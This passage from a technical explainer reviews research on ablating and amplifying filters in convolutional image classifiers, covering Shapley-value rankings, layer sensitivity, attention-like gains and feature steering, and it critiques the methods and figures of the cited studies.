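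With a cat score of 4, whichever filter is restored second gets the credit, so each again gets ½. The Shapley value therefore gives redundant filters credit that single ablations do not, but it doesn't show whether removing one of them would do harm. It also divides credit among copies. If any one of 100 identical filters is enough, each gets 0.01, and all of them may rank low even though the network needs at least one.

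In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to whole convolutional networks. They chose it because it is the only way to divide the total that meets three conditions: a filter that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable filters get equal shares, and when two performance measures are added together, a filter's share of the combined measure is the sum of its shares of each. The second condition is why A and B get equal shares.

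### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou mainly studied Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. Calculating a filter's Shapley value exactly would require testing every subset of filters, so they estimated it by sampling. In each run, they removed the filters one by one in random order and recorded how much accuracy fell at each step. The estimate for a filter is the average fall in accuracy when it was removed, taken over many runs.

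Two shortcuts make this practical. First, each run stops once accuracy falls below a threshold and counts the remaining steps as zero, because removing about a tenth of the filters at random is enough to ruin the network. Second, the algorithm looks only for the top 100 filters. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the 100th largest value. In a test on a smaller network, this cut the number of samples to 8.7 per cent. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

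The network's fragility lowers the Shapley values of redundant filters relative to unique ones. Suppose the network works normally until a tenth of its filters are missing and then fails completely. A filter with no substitute earns credit throughout that first tenth of a run, while a filter with one duplicate earns credit only if the duplicate has already gone, which is true on average 5 per cent of the time over the same period. The duplicated filter's value is therefore a twentieth of the unique filter's, rather than the half that the two-filter example might suggest. In a large network, the filters with high Shapley values are mostly those that have no substitute.

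Ghorbani and Zou removed each filter by replacing its output with its mean over a set of images, though they call this "zeroing out". Removing the top 10 filters reduced accuracy from 74 per cent to 38. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent, and removing the top 30, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. They ranked the filters on one half of the validation images and measured the loss of accuracy on the other half, so the ranking was not fitted to quirks of the test images.

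More of the top 100 filters were in early layers than in late ones. The researchers then repeated the search for single classes, such as zebras and carousels, after excluding the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. The filters most important to a single class were more often in deeper layers. Removing the top 40 of these severely damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. Accuracy on carousels was 20 per cent after 10 filters were removed and 8 per cent after 20.

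Ranking filters by Shapley value was a more effective way to find sets of filters whose removal does damage than ranking them by weight size, output size or the effect of removing each filter alone. Single removals might do worse because filters interact. Measurement error might also contribute, because the class rankings used only 25 images per class. Removing one filter can change accuracy on those images only in steps of 4 percentage points, so most filters would probably tie at zero. Each Shapley value averages over many removals, so it can separate filters more finely.

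Filters with negative Shapley values lower performance on average. Ghorbani and Zou looked for them in a network that classified faces by gender and was much less accurate for Black women than for other groups. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent and slightly lowered accuracy on the original test data. A filter that helps on one set of faces can therefore lower accuracy on another, so the ranking depends on the chosen measure of performance.

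### Removing a class's filters or keeping only those

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether a network needs a small set of filters to recognise a class, and whether that set is enough. They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places. For each class, they ranked the filters by how much accuracy on that class fell in the training images when they set each filter to zero alone. They then removed sets of filters, without retraining the network, and measured accuracy on validation images.

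They measured performance on a single class by balanced accuracy, which averages how often the network recognises the class and how often it correctly rejects images of other classes. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For ski resorts, the four top-ranked filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. The table shows the results of larger removals.

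| Filters removed | Ski resorts, balanced accuracy | All 365 classes, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. So 4 per cent of the layer's filters were both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a typical class, provided the earlier layers remained intact.

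The filters were ranked by removing them one at a time, which can miss redundant filters. This method evidently missed few here, since removing 20 filters brought accuracy on most classes close to chance. In a similar layer of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search and found that 10 filters supported most of a class's accuracy.

The filters that matter for ski resorts also matter for other classes. Losing all accuracy on ski resorts would lower the average over 365 classes by at most 100/365, or 0.27 percentage points. The average fell by 0.7 points, so more than half of the fall came from other classes, presumably ones whose images also contain snow or trees. Bau and colleagues found that filters important to many classes tended to match a recognisable concept better than filters important to one class or none.

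The 20 filters are "nearly sufficient" in the sense that they carry most of the information that separates ski resorts from an average scene, but they would not make a good ski resort detector in practice. A balanced accuracy of 77.7 per cent means that the rate of correct recognitions exceeds the rate of false alarms by 55.4 percentage points (2 × 77.7 − 100). The network could reach that figure by recognising 60 per cent of ski resorts and mislabelling 4.6 per cent of other scenes as ski resorts. Other scenes are 364 times as common in the validation set, so most of the images it labelled "ski resort" would then show something else.

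### Top, bottom and random

If a ranking is good, removing the top-ranked filters should do more harm than removing random ones, and removing the bottom-ranked filters should do less. A ranking method can pass or fail this test depending on whether the experimenter ranks filters within each layer or across the whole network.

Amjad and colleagues trained 35 to 50 copies of fully connected networks for each setting, ranked the units by their mutual information with the class, and removed more and more of them. Across a whole network trained on handwritten digits, removing the least informative units did more harm than removing random ones. Within a single layer, however, removing the most informative units did the most harm.

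This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, comes from combining data across layers, as in the earlier example of selectivity. Individual units in the first hidden layer carried little information about the class, but the second layer built its informative features from them. The second layer also contained many redundant units. A ranking across the whole network therefore put the first layer at the bottom, and removing the lowest-ranked units destroyed the input to the rest of the network. The results within layers were clear for networks with ReLUs, but weaker with batch normalisation or with sigmoid units, an older alternative to the ReLU.

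In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. The fourth layer, which had 500 units, was more redundant. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of its highest-ranked units to disable the network, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

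Scores for individual units can also miss groups of units that are informative only together. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that each output 0 or 1, where the class is "yes" if exactly one of them outputs 1. Each unit alone has zero mutual information with the class, but the two together determine it.

Li and colleagues ranked the filters within each layer of convolutional networks by L1 norm. They found that removing the filters with the smallest norms did less harm than removing random filters or those with the largest norms. When they removed 90 per cent of a layer's filters, removing the smallest was less harmful than removing random ones in every layer.

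In *DropNet*, Tan and Motani (2020) compared removing the most active filters, the least active filters and random ones, both within each layer and across the whole network. They measured activity as a filter's average output after the ReLU. In each round they removed a fifth of the filters, reset the others to their initial weights and trained the network again. Removing the most active filters across the whole network gave the worst results in nearly every comparison, and random removal usually fell in between. In VGG-19, however, removing the least active filters across the whole network was worse than removing random ones, and removing the least active within each layer worked best. Average outputs probably differ too much between layers to compare, as mutual information did in Amjad and colleagues' networks.

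These results are hard to compare with the others because Tan and Motani retrained the network from its initial weights in each round. They therefore measured how well the remaining filters could learn the task, not how much a trained network depended on the removed ones. Retraining can also hide the advantage of a good ranking. In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018), networks that lost 25 to 50 per cent of their filters at random performed as well after further training as networks pruned by the leading methods.

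A random control also has to include enough random sets. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) tested 140 channels that appeared to produce an illusion-like effect in an image-denoising model. Ablating them reduced the effect by 43.8 per cent. Ablating random sets of 140 channels from the same layer reduced it by 4.7 per cent on average across 500 sets, but the middle 95 per cent of results ranged from a reduction of 28.2 per cent to an increase of 21.4 per cent. With only one random set, an experimenter could have concluded either that the selected channels differed little from random ones or that random ablation strengthened the illusion. About four of the 500 sets reduced the effect as much as the selected channels did, so the selection is probably meaningful, though less clearly so than the gap between 43.8 and 4.7 per cent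 suggests.

### Weights, slices and whole filters

Removing half of a layer's weights is a different test from removing half of its filters, because a filter that is missing some of its weights still produces a distorted feature map.

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed weights from AlexNet one layer at a time. The intact network ranked the correct class among its top five for 79.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs. By the same measure, accuracy stayed at 70.8 per cent or above when the third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer lost half its weights. It fell to 60.7 per cent when the second layer lost half, and to 26.9 per cent when the first did. The network lost less than 30 per cent of its performance when over 70 per cent of the weights were removed from an upper layer, but fell almost to chance when the first layer lost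 that share.

Removing whole filters did more harm than removing the same proportion of scattered weights. This was true in every layer and at every proportion from 10 to 90 per cent, with one exception where the difference was not significant. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a filter with missing weights can still detect a rough version of its pattern, because many of its inputs carry overlapping information. So although AlexNet tolerates losing 70 per cent of an upper layer's weights, it may not tolerate losing 70 per cent of that layer's filters.

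*Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) reports a similar difference after retraining VGG-11, which had an intact accuracy of 76 per cent on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Removing individual weights at random reduced accuracy to 1 per cent, which is chance, and brief retraining restored it to 68 per cent. When larger parts of each layer were silenced at random, accuracy recovered to only 61 per cent.

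Removing two-dimensional slices of filters lies between these two tests. In *A Deeper Look into Convolutions via Eigenvalue-based Pruning*, Cugu and Akbas (2021) looked for "expert kernels", slices whose removal greatly increases error. They trained residual networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, then deleted the slices that scored below a threshold, in all layers at once and without retraining.

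In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, deleting slices that held 90.3 per cent of the weights changed accuracy only from 89.08 to 89.07 per cent. These slices were chosen by a ranking based on each slice's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly it can stretch certain patterns. A ranking by the smallest eigenvalue deleted all the same slices and some more, for a total of 92.2 per cent of the weights. Deleting the extra slices, which held less than 2 per cent of the network's weights, lowered accuracy by a further 22 points, to 67.1 per cent.

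A small eigenvalue can be misleading. For example, the standard edge detector with rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1) responds strongly to vertical edges, but all its eigenvalues are zero. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is √12, or about 3.5. This fits Cugu and Akbas's finding that the spectral norm was the safest of their scores.

The training penalty limits what we can conclude from the 90 per cent figure. It pushes most weights towards zero, so many of the deleted slices were already close to zero and did almost nothing. The experiment shows that a residual network can learn to work with a small minority of its slices, but a network trained without the penalty may rely on more of them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Each Layer Non-trivial in CNN?*, also report that they could set some of a trained residual network's kernels to zero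 and keep similar or equal test performance.

### Which layers suffer most

When Cheney and colleagues removed whole filters from AlexNet, the first layer was again the most fragile. Removing 30 per cent of its filters reduced the network's performance by over 70 per cent, and removing half reduced it by over 95 per cent. In the second to fifth layers, performance fell almost linearly as more filters were removed. The researchers suggest that first-layer filters depend on each other, so some are of little use without the rest. Damage in the first layer also affects every later layer, but they doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the third, fourth and fifth layers were about equally robust.

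Meyes and colleagues found a different pattern in VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers. They removed each filter in turn along with the filters whose weights were most similar to it, in groups of 1, 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the layer. This test is demanding because it removes likely substitutes together. At 10 per cent, two layers were far more sensitive than the rest. The paper numbers them 33 and 46, apparently counting normalisation and ReLU steps, which would make them the eleventh and fifteenth convolutional layers. At 25 per cent, several earlier layers also became much more sensitive, but layer 40, between the two, was hardly affected.

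The method could explain part of this pattern. Meyes and colleagues silenced filters by setting their weights and biases to zero, but their network used batch normalisation. Unless they also changed the normalisation step, each silenced filter would have produced a constant map instead of zeros. Layers where those constants were large would look unusually important. Cheney and colleagues' AlexNet did not have this problem because it had no batch normalisation.

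Accuracy on some classes improved after an ablation, especially when the group of filters was small and the layer mattered little overall. Similarly, removing one unit from the small digit network cut overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7. Meyes and colleagues suggest that a network learns to misclassify a few images of one class in order to classify many others correctly, and that ablation can reverse this. A simpler possibility is that the damaged network answers "five" too often, which raises accuracy on fives while causing errors on other digits. VGG-19 also had only 50 validation images per class, so one more correct answer raises a class's accuracy by 2 points.

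The filters in the two sensitive layers were important to the trained network, but retraining could make up for the loss of most of them. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each layer in separate trials, froze the layers preceding the damaged one and retrained the network. After one pass through the 1.2 million training images, top-five accuracy was within 1 point of the original, although the initial loss had varied by up to 30 points between trials. They then alternated removal and retraining until they had removed about 80 per cent of the layer's filters, and accuracy still returned to within 4 points of the original.

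Chen and colleagues divided the weights of several networks into ten bands by size, removed one band at a time and retrained for 20 epochs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered on CIFAR-10 after losing any band except the one with the largest weights. Removing that band left them near 10 per cent accuracy, which is chance. Using finer divisions, the researchers traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent of weights. A ResNet-18 that starts from random weights normally learns CIFAR-10 to well above chance within 20 epochs, so a network that stays at 10 per cent has probably lost the ability to train under those settings, rather than lost information that the remaining weights cannot relearn.

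## Amplifying filters

Ablating a filter shows what a network loses without it, while amplifying it shows whether more of its output pushes the network towards a particular answer. The loss expansion in α gives no reason to expect amplification to improve a well-trained network on the task it has already learned. Researchers have therefore mostly used it for other purposes, such as finding one object in a cluttered picture or turning the answer "cat" into "dog". The gains they use range from about 1.3 to 50 or more, and experiments at the two ends test different things.

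### What a gain can and cannot change

A gain multiplies the filter's output. If a dog filter outputs 0.4 at one position and 0 everywhere else, a gain of 5 turns the 0.4 into 2 and leaves the zeros unchanged. Amplification can therefore strengthen weak evidence of a dog, but it can't create evidence where the filter outputs 0. To do that, an experimenter has to add a constant to the filter's output map or overwrite the map with a high value.

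Amplifying every filter equally may not change the network's answer. If the final layer has no biases, doubling all its inputs doubles every class score. Scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" become 4 and 2, so "dog" is still the answer, but the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, now gives it 88 per cent instead of 73. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to changing the softmax temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme.

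The size of the gain matters too. Suppose a dog filter responds weakly to a photograph of a cat and adds 0.5 to the dog score and 0.2 to the cat score. All the other filters together add 5 and 8. With a gain of α on the dog filter,

dog score = 5 + 0.5α

cat score = 8 + 0.2α

At a gain of 1.3, the scores are almost unchanged, at 5.65 for "dog" and 8.26 for "cat". "Dog" overtakes "cat" at a gain of 10. At 50, the scores are 30 for "dog" and 18 for "cat", and the amplified filter contributes five sixths of the dog score. At still higher gains, the other filters stop mattering, and the network chooses whichever class gives the amplified filter the largest weight. The photograph then has almost no influence, as long as the filter's map isn't zero everywhere.

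The effect is similar with more ReLU layers between the filter and the scores, because a sufficiently amplified map outweighs the biases and the other maps in each layer. The weighted sums in those layers are then far larger than any in training, so the layers' behaviour in training may not predict how they will respond.

### Small gains across a whole layer

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, based the gains they applied on neuroscience. According to the feature similarity gain model of attention, when an animal attends to a feature such as upward motion, neurons that prefer that feature become more active and neurons that prefer the opposite become less active. Lindsay and Miller wanted to know whether changes of this kind and size could improve performance on a visual task.

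The study used a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its final layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, each for a different category, such as toaster, artichoke or bathtub. Each classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, 35 of which showed its category. The test images were much harder. Merged images laid one photograph transparently over another, and array images put four small photographs in a grid. Half the test images contained the category in question, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. With no gains applied, the classifiers averaged 64.4 per cent on merged images and 55.6 per cent on array images.

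The gain for each filter depended on its tuning value *f*, which measures how strongly it prefers the category:

f = (mean output for the category − mean output for all images) / standard deviation of the outputs

gain = 1 + βf

Here β sets the overall strength. If a filter's output averages 3 over all images and 4 over toasters, with a standard deviation of 2, its tuning value for toasters is 0.5. With β at 0.75, a search for toasters multiplies the filter's map by 1.375. If the same filter averages 2 over artichokes, a search for artichokes multiplies its map by 0.625. The gain is the same at every position in the map.

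Gains helped more in later layers. In the last of the 13 convolutional layers, they raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on merged images and 22.8 points on array images, to about 83 and 78 per cent. Lindsay and Miller picked the best strength for each category and layer, so a strength fixed in advance would probably have done somewhat worse.

These improvements came from modest changes to the filters' outputs. In the later layers, performance peaked at a β of roughly 0.75, and the average size of a tuning value was 0.38, so the average change in a filter's output was 0.75 × 0.38, or 28.5 per cent. Outputs were typically multiplied by about 1.29 or 0.71. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) gives 20 to 30 per cent as the typical rise in a neuron's firing rate when an animal attends to the place the neuron responds to. Attention to a feature may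 have smaller effects. In one of the recordings that Lindsay and Miller cite, the change was about 7 per cent. Small changes could improve performance this much because they altered all 512 maps in the layer at once, each in the direction given by its tuning value.

Two controls suggest that the direction of each change mattered. Scaling activity without regard to tuning did not improve performance, and reversing the sign of every tuning value made it worse. Lindsay and Miller also tried adding to the feature maps instead of multiplying them, and strengthening some filters without weakening any. Using multiplication to strengthen some filters and weaken others generally worked best, so part of the benefit probably came from weakening filters tuned to other things.

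### More hits and more false alarms

Strengthening the filters that respond to toasters makes a network more likely to report a toaster, including when there isn't one. Psychologists separate the useful part of such a change from the bias with two measures from signal detection theory:

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0. A higher d′ means the network better distinguishes images with a toaster from those without one. A lower c means it applies the label "toaster" more readily. The table gives invented figures for a network that initially applies the label too rarely.

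| Strength of the gains | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 75% | 20% | 77.5% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| High | 95% | 60% | 67.5% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

Lindsay and Miller found a similar pattern in the last convolutional layer. At modest strengths, the hit rate rose substantially for most categories, while the false alarm rate rose only a little. At higher strengths, the false alarm rate caught up, and accuracy eventually fell below its starting level. In early layers, increasing the strength moved the two rates in more or less random directions.

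The classifier was conservative, so simply lowering its threshold could also have raised its hit rate. Lindsay and Miller therefore compared the effect of the gains with that of varying the threshold with no gains applied. The gains in the last convolutional layer gave a better balance of hits and false alarms, so they did improve the information reaching the classifier.

They also compared two ways of amplifying on a task with striped patterns (gratings), in which the network had to detect whether a given orientation appeared in a given quarter of the image. Amplifying all maps in that quarter and weakening them elsewhere raised sensitivity more, while amplifying the filters that preferred the orientation lowered the criterion more. This makes sense because amplifying a whole filter strengthens all its responses, including those to things that merely resemble the target.

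One weakness of the design is that a yes-or-no classifier has only one category to recognise, whereas the original network chose among 1,000. Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept all 1,000 classes. They inserted 512 gains, one for each filter, after the fourth of VGG-16's five blocks and trained a separate set for each target and strength. All gains started at 1 and could not become negative, and the rest of the network stayed fixed. Hits and false alarms again both rose with strength, and moderate strengths gave a net improvement in sensitivity. This held for ordinary photographs, blends of two photographs and natural images chosen because they fool networks.

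Luo and colleagues also tested a well-known photograph of a Dalmatian that is hard to make out against a speckled background. Without the gains, the network's first guess was "shower curtain", at 5 per cent. With the gains for Dalmatians, it was "dalmatian", at 55 per cent. This example alone doesn't show whether the gains improved the network's vision or biased it towards answering "dalmatian", because gains trained to favour Dalmatians also produce false sightings of them.

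### A filter's preference is a weak guide to its effect

Amplifying a filter that responds strongly to toasters may not make the network more likely to answer "toaster". Lindsay and Miller measured the effect of amplification separately, with what they call a gradient value. For images that contain the category, they calculated how the network's error would change if the activity in a filter's map rose slightly, reversed the sign, and averaged over positions and images. A positive value means more activity would make the network more likely to name the category.

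Across the 20 categories, the correlation between a filter's tuning values and its gradient values averaged about 0.2 in the earliest layers and rose to about 0.5 in the last. Both figures are above chance, but even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. In the last four convolutional layers, some filters with a strong preference for a category had gradient values near zero or below it. Amplifying a filter with a negative gradient value would make the network less likely to name the category the filter prefers. Lindsay and Miller connect this with what Morcos and colleagues found, that selectivity did not predict the effect of ablation.

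When Lindsay and Miller set the gains by gradient values instead of tuning values, the improvement was about the same in the last layers and larger in the middle of the network. The difference was significant in layers 5 to 8 for merged images and 5 to 9 for array images. The gradient values had an advantage because Lindsay and Miller computed them to improve the same task they tested, though on different images.

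The right filters to amplify also depend on the task. Lindsay and Miller compared two tasks that direct attention to the same orientation. One asks whether that orientation is present, and the other asks what colour the grating with that orientation is. The match between tuning and gradient values improved with depth for the detection task but was best in the lower layers for the colour task. A single ranking of filters by their response to one orientation, such as vertical, therefore could not identify the best filters to amplify for both tasks.

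### Why early amplification fades

Amplifying filters in an early layer of VGG-16 according to their tuning did little to improve performance. To find out why, Lindsay and Miller applied gains at layer 2, 6, 8, 10 or 12, with a β of 0.5, and recorded the average output of the filters in every layer while the network processed gratings. For each filter and orientation, they divided the output with gains by the output without them.

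In the layer that received the gains, the ratio was above 1 for filters that preferred the attended orientation and below 1 for filters that preferred others, as the formula implies. This pattern faded over the next layers. A filter that prefers vertical stripes combines many maps from the layer before it, not just those of vertical filters, with positive and negative weights. Strengthening the vertical filters in one layer therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen those in the next.

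Gains set by gradient values did the reverse, producing little of the pattern in the layer that received them, but the pattern emerged as the changes passed through the network and was clear in the final layer. The mismatch between layers also explains why tuning gains worked no better when applied to all layers at once than when applied to one. Gains in an early layer could even counteract those in a later one.

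How sharply filters are tuned doesn't fully explain the advantage of later layers. For gratings, filters in the middle layers had the strongest preferences for orientation, but amplification helped most at layer 10, where it raised accuracy by 14.4 points.

Gains applied early in a network can improve performance if the network learns to use them. Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019), in *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*, trained small fully connected networks to detect up to 500 different objects, made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits. A cue indicated the target object by changing the network's gains and biases, and the network learned these adjustments together with its weights. Adjusting the input as well as the hidden layer helped most when there were many objects and few hidden units. A small hidden layer can't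 represent every feature that any task might need, so it helps to select features before that layer.

Switching off the gains in these trained networks reduced average performance by 43 per cent, compared with only 3.9 per cent for the adjustable biases. This comparison overstates how much the task requires gains. When Thorat and colleagues trained one of the networks with only the biases adjustable, it reached 90.9 per cent, against 94.8 per cent with only the gains adjustable. The first network relied on its gains because both kinds of adjustment were available during training.

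### Eight filters at fifty times their output

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used far larger gains in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They built a searchable database of facts about a network's parts, so that a user could ask in plain English, for example, which filters respond to dogs. They then amplified and ablated the filters that the search returned, to test whether those filters influenced the class the user had asked about. The small network had 224 filters in three convolutional layers and was trained on CIFAR-10 to 84.66 per cent accuracy.

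Their measure of selectivity starts with a filter's mean output for each of the ten classes, divided by the total over all ten. If *p* is the resulting list of shares and H(p) its entropy, then

selectivity = 1 − H(p) / log 10

The formula gives a value from 0 to 1, like the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues. As printed, it gives one number per filter, but the paper reports different values for different classes, such as 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats in filter 81 of the last convolutional layer. The class values must therefore involve some further step.

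A search for filters associated with cats would include filter 81, but amplifying it favours dogs more. Early in the project, requests to turn a dog into a cat sometimes raised the probability of "dog". Chouman and colleagues therefore selected a filter for a class only if it responded more to that class than to any other.

Each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes was tested with an image of the first class, amplifying eight filters for the second class by 30, 50 and 70 times after the ReLU. A trial succeeded if the network's answer changed to the second class and the probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. Filters chosen by selectivity and the extra rule succeeded in 76.3 per cent of the 270 trials. Filters chosen by selectivity alone succeeded in 58.9 per cent, and random filters in 6.7 per cent on average over three draws. Because the trials repeat the same pairs at three gains,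 they provide less independent evidence than 270 different pairs would, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

Amplifying eight random filters produced the desired class only 6.7 per cent of the time, which shows that the selected filters steer the answer in a particular direction. The control doesn't show that gains of this size leave the rest of the network working normally. If random amplification always changed the prediction, and did so to each of the nine wrong classes equally often, it would produce the desired class about 11 per cent of the time, which is more than was observed. A better measure of disruption would be how often random amplification changed the prediction at all.

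The success rate rose from 44 per cent at a gain of 10 times to around 80 per cent at 70 times, then levelled off. The simple calculation with the dog filter predicts such a plateau, because once the amplified filters dominate the scores, amplifying them further no longer changes which class scores highest. In the trials that still failed at the plateau, the selected filters probably favoured a third class or barely responded to the image.

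Chouman and colleagues then searched for settings that would work for the pairs that had failed, trying gains of up to 1,000, repeated amplification and other images. Of the 90 pairs, 88 succeeded at least once. Only airplane to automobile and ship to truck never did, and the filters for airplane and automobile, at least, overlap heavily. Searching like this raises the success rate of almost any method, so the fairer figure is the 76.3 per cent from settings fixed in advance, which they use as their main result.

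Some of the supporting numbers are inconsistent. A success rate of 80 per cent at a gain of 70 means that 72 of the 90 pairs succeeded, so at most 18 can have failed at every gain, but the paper counts 25. It also reports success in 78 per cent of changes from a vehicle to an animal, 36 per cent from an animal to a vehicle, and about half within each group. Weighted by the number of pairs, these rates average about 54 per cent, well below the 72 per cent reported for all gains together. The main comparison with random filters doesn't depend on these figures, but the breakdown by type of change needs checking before anyone relies on it.

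### Silencing the same kind of filter

Chouman and colleagues also ran the opposite test. For each class, they took images that the intact network classified correctly and set the maps of the eight top-ranked filters for that class to zero. Accuracy fell from 100 to 61.7 per cent, compared with a drop of only 3.6 points when they silenced eight random filters. Because they used only correctly classified images, accuracy could not rise in either case.

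The paper's text gives 100 of these images per class, but a table caption gives 1,000 correctly classified images per class. The second figure can't be right if the images came from the CIFAR-10 test set, as the text indicates, because that set has only 1,000 images per class and the network misclassifies about 15 per cent of all test images. Most likely, 1,000 is the total for the ten classes. The average result is reasonably precise either way, but with 100 images per class, each image changes that class's accuracy by one percentage point.

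The uncertainty matters most for deer, the one exception among the ten classes. For this class, the selected filters did only 4.7 points more damage than random ones, a difference of about five images. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to deer having fewer selective filters, with the selectivity spread more thinly among them.

The damage grew steadily with the number of filters silenced. The gap between silencing selected filters and silencing random ones was 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. With all eight silenced, the network still classified more than 60 per cent of the images correctly, so other filters evidently carry much of the evidence for a typical class. Although amplifying eight filters to 50 times their normal output can be enough to force the answer "dog", those filters supply only part of what the network uses to recognise real dogs.

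### How a gain of 50 differs from a gain of 1.3

A rough calculation shows how much the two experiments differ. Suppose all eight amplified filters are in Chouman and colleagues' last convolutional layer, which has 128 filters, and that all 128 normally contribute equally. Before amplification, the eight supply 6 per cent of the layer's total output. A gain of 1.3 raises their share to 8 per cent and leaves the next layer's input roughly as usual, whereas a gain of 50 raises their share to 77 per cent and gives the next layer more than four times its usual total input.

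A small gain therefore tests whether slightly more of a filter's output would help the network while everything else still contributes. A very large gain tests which class a group of filters favours when almost nothing else affects the result. This gives information about the weights that lead from those filters to the class scores, but little about how the network processes an ordinary photograph. Chouman and colleagues' tool has a default gain of 1.5, but their tests started at 10 and so do not show whether a gain near the default would change any answers.

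Some engineers avoid large gains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) rescales a network's activations to make it harder to fool with deliberately altered images. It keeps its scaling factors between 0 and 1 to prevent extreme changes and keep the distribution close to the original.

### Turning a feature up and down

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) looked for features spread over many filters instead of choosing whole filters. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a layer's output as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Flovik trained one on the 512 numbers that enter the final layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as church, golf ball and petrol pump. Each class had one dominant feature.

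To change the influence of a feature, Flovik rescaled the weights of the final layer:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 ± t|c|)

Here *c* is how much the feature contributes to the input that the weight multiplies, and *t* is the strength of the edit. Flovik calls the strength α, but it isn't a gain in the sense used here. The plus sign enhances the feature and the minus sign suppresses it. Each of the 512 inputs is the average of one feature map, and all the weights that multiply the same input change by the same factor. The edit is therefore equivalent to giving each map in the last block its own gain. Because of the absolute value, enhancing a feature also amplifies maps that the feature normally lowers.

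As the strength of suppression increased, accuracy on the class at first stayed the same and then dropped sharply. Flovik describes this with a critical threshold, the strength at which the class score, leaving out the bias, falls to zero. Let *z* be the original score and *R* the same sum with each term multiplied by its |c|. As long as no factor has reached zero,

critical strength ≈ z / R

Suppose one map adds 6 to the church score and has a |c| of 0.5, while another subtracts 1 and has a |c| of 0. Then z is 5, R is 3, and the critical strength is about 1.67. At that strength the first map's factor is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, so it adds 1, which cancels the other map's contribution. If some factors have already reached zero, the formula underestimates the strength required. For ResNet-18, the formula was a good approximation for most images.

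A low threshold means that the class relies heavily on the feature. Thresholds varied by class, and this variation seemed to come more from the classifier than from the autoencoder, since ten autoencoders trained from different starting points gave nearly the same curves. When the classifier was fine-tuned with batches of 8 or 16 images, Flovik could reduce accuracy to near zero for every class. With batches of 64 to 128, only some classes could be fully suppressed, and in a few cases accuracy fell and then partly recovered as suppression grew stronger.

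Suppressing a feature changed accuracy on its class much more than enhancing one did. Suppressing the dominant church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. Enhancing the golf ball feature left accuracy on golf balls nearly perfect. This contrast is smaller than it looks, because accuracy on golf balls was already near 100 per cent and had no room to rise. More interestingly, the enhanced network misclassified few images of other classes as golf balls. Enhancement multiplies the feature's existing activation, which is presumably small in photographs without a golf ball.

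An ambiguous photograph containing both a church and a golf ball shows an effect of enhancement that the averages hide. The network first classified the photograph as "church". Either suppressing the church feature or enhancing the golf ball feature changed the classification to "golf ball". Enhancement can evidently change the prediction when evidence for a class is present but too weak to make it the top prediction.

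One feature had opposite effects on different classes. It responded to tower-like shapes, which appear both in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and enhancing it raised accuracy, but churches were largely unaffected. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches from other features, such as steeples and stained glass. For chain saws, accuracy rose slightly when the feature was suppressed and fell slightly when it was enhanced, so the feature apparently counts as evidence against a chain saw. An experimenter who looked only at which images activate the feature would have expected it to matter for churches and would have had no reason to expect an effect on chain saws.

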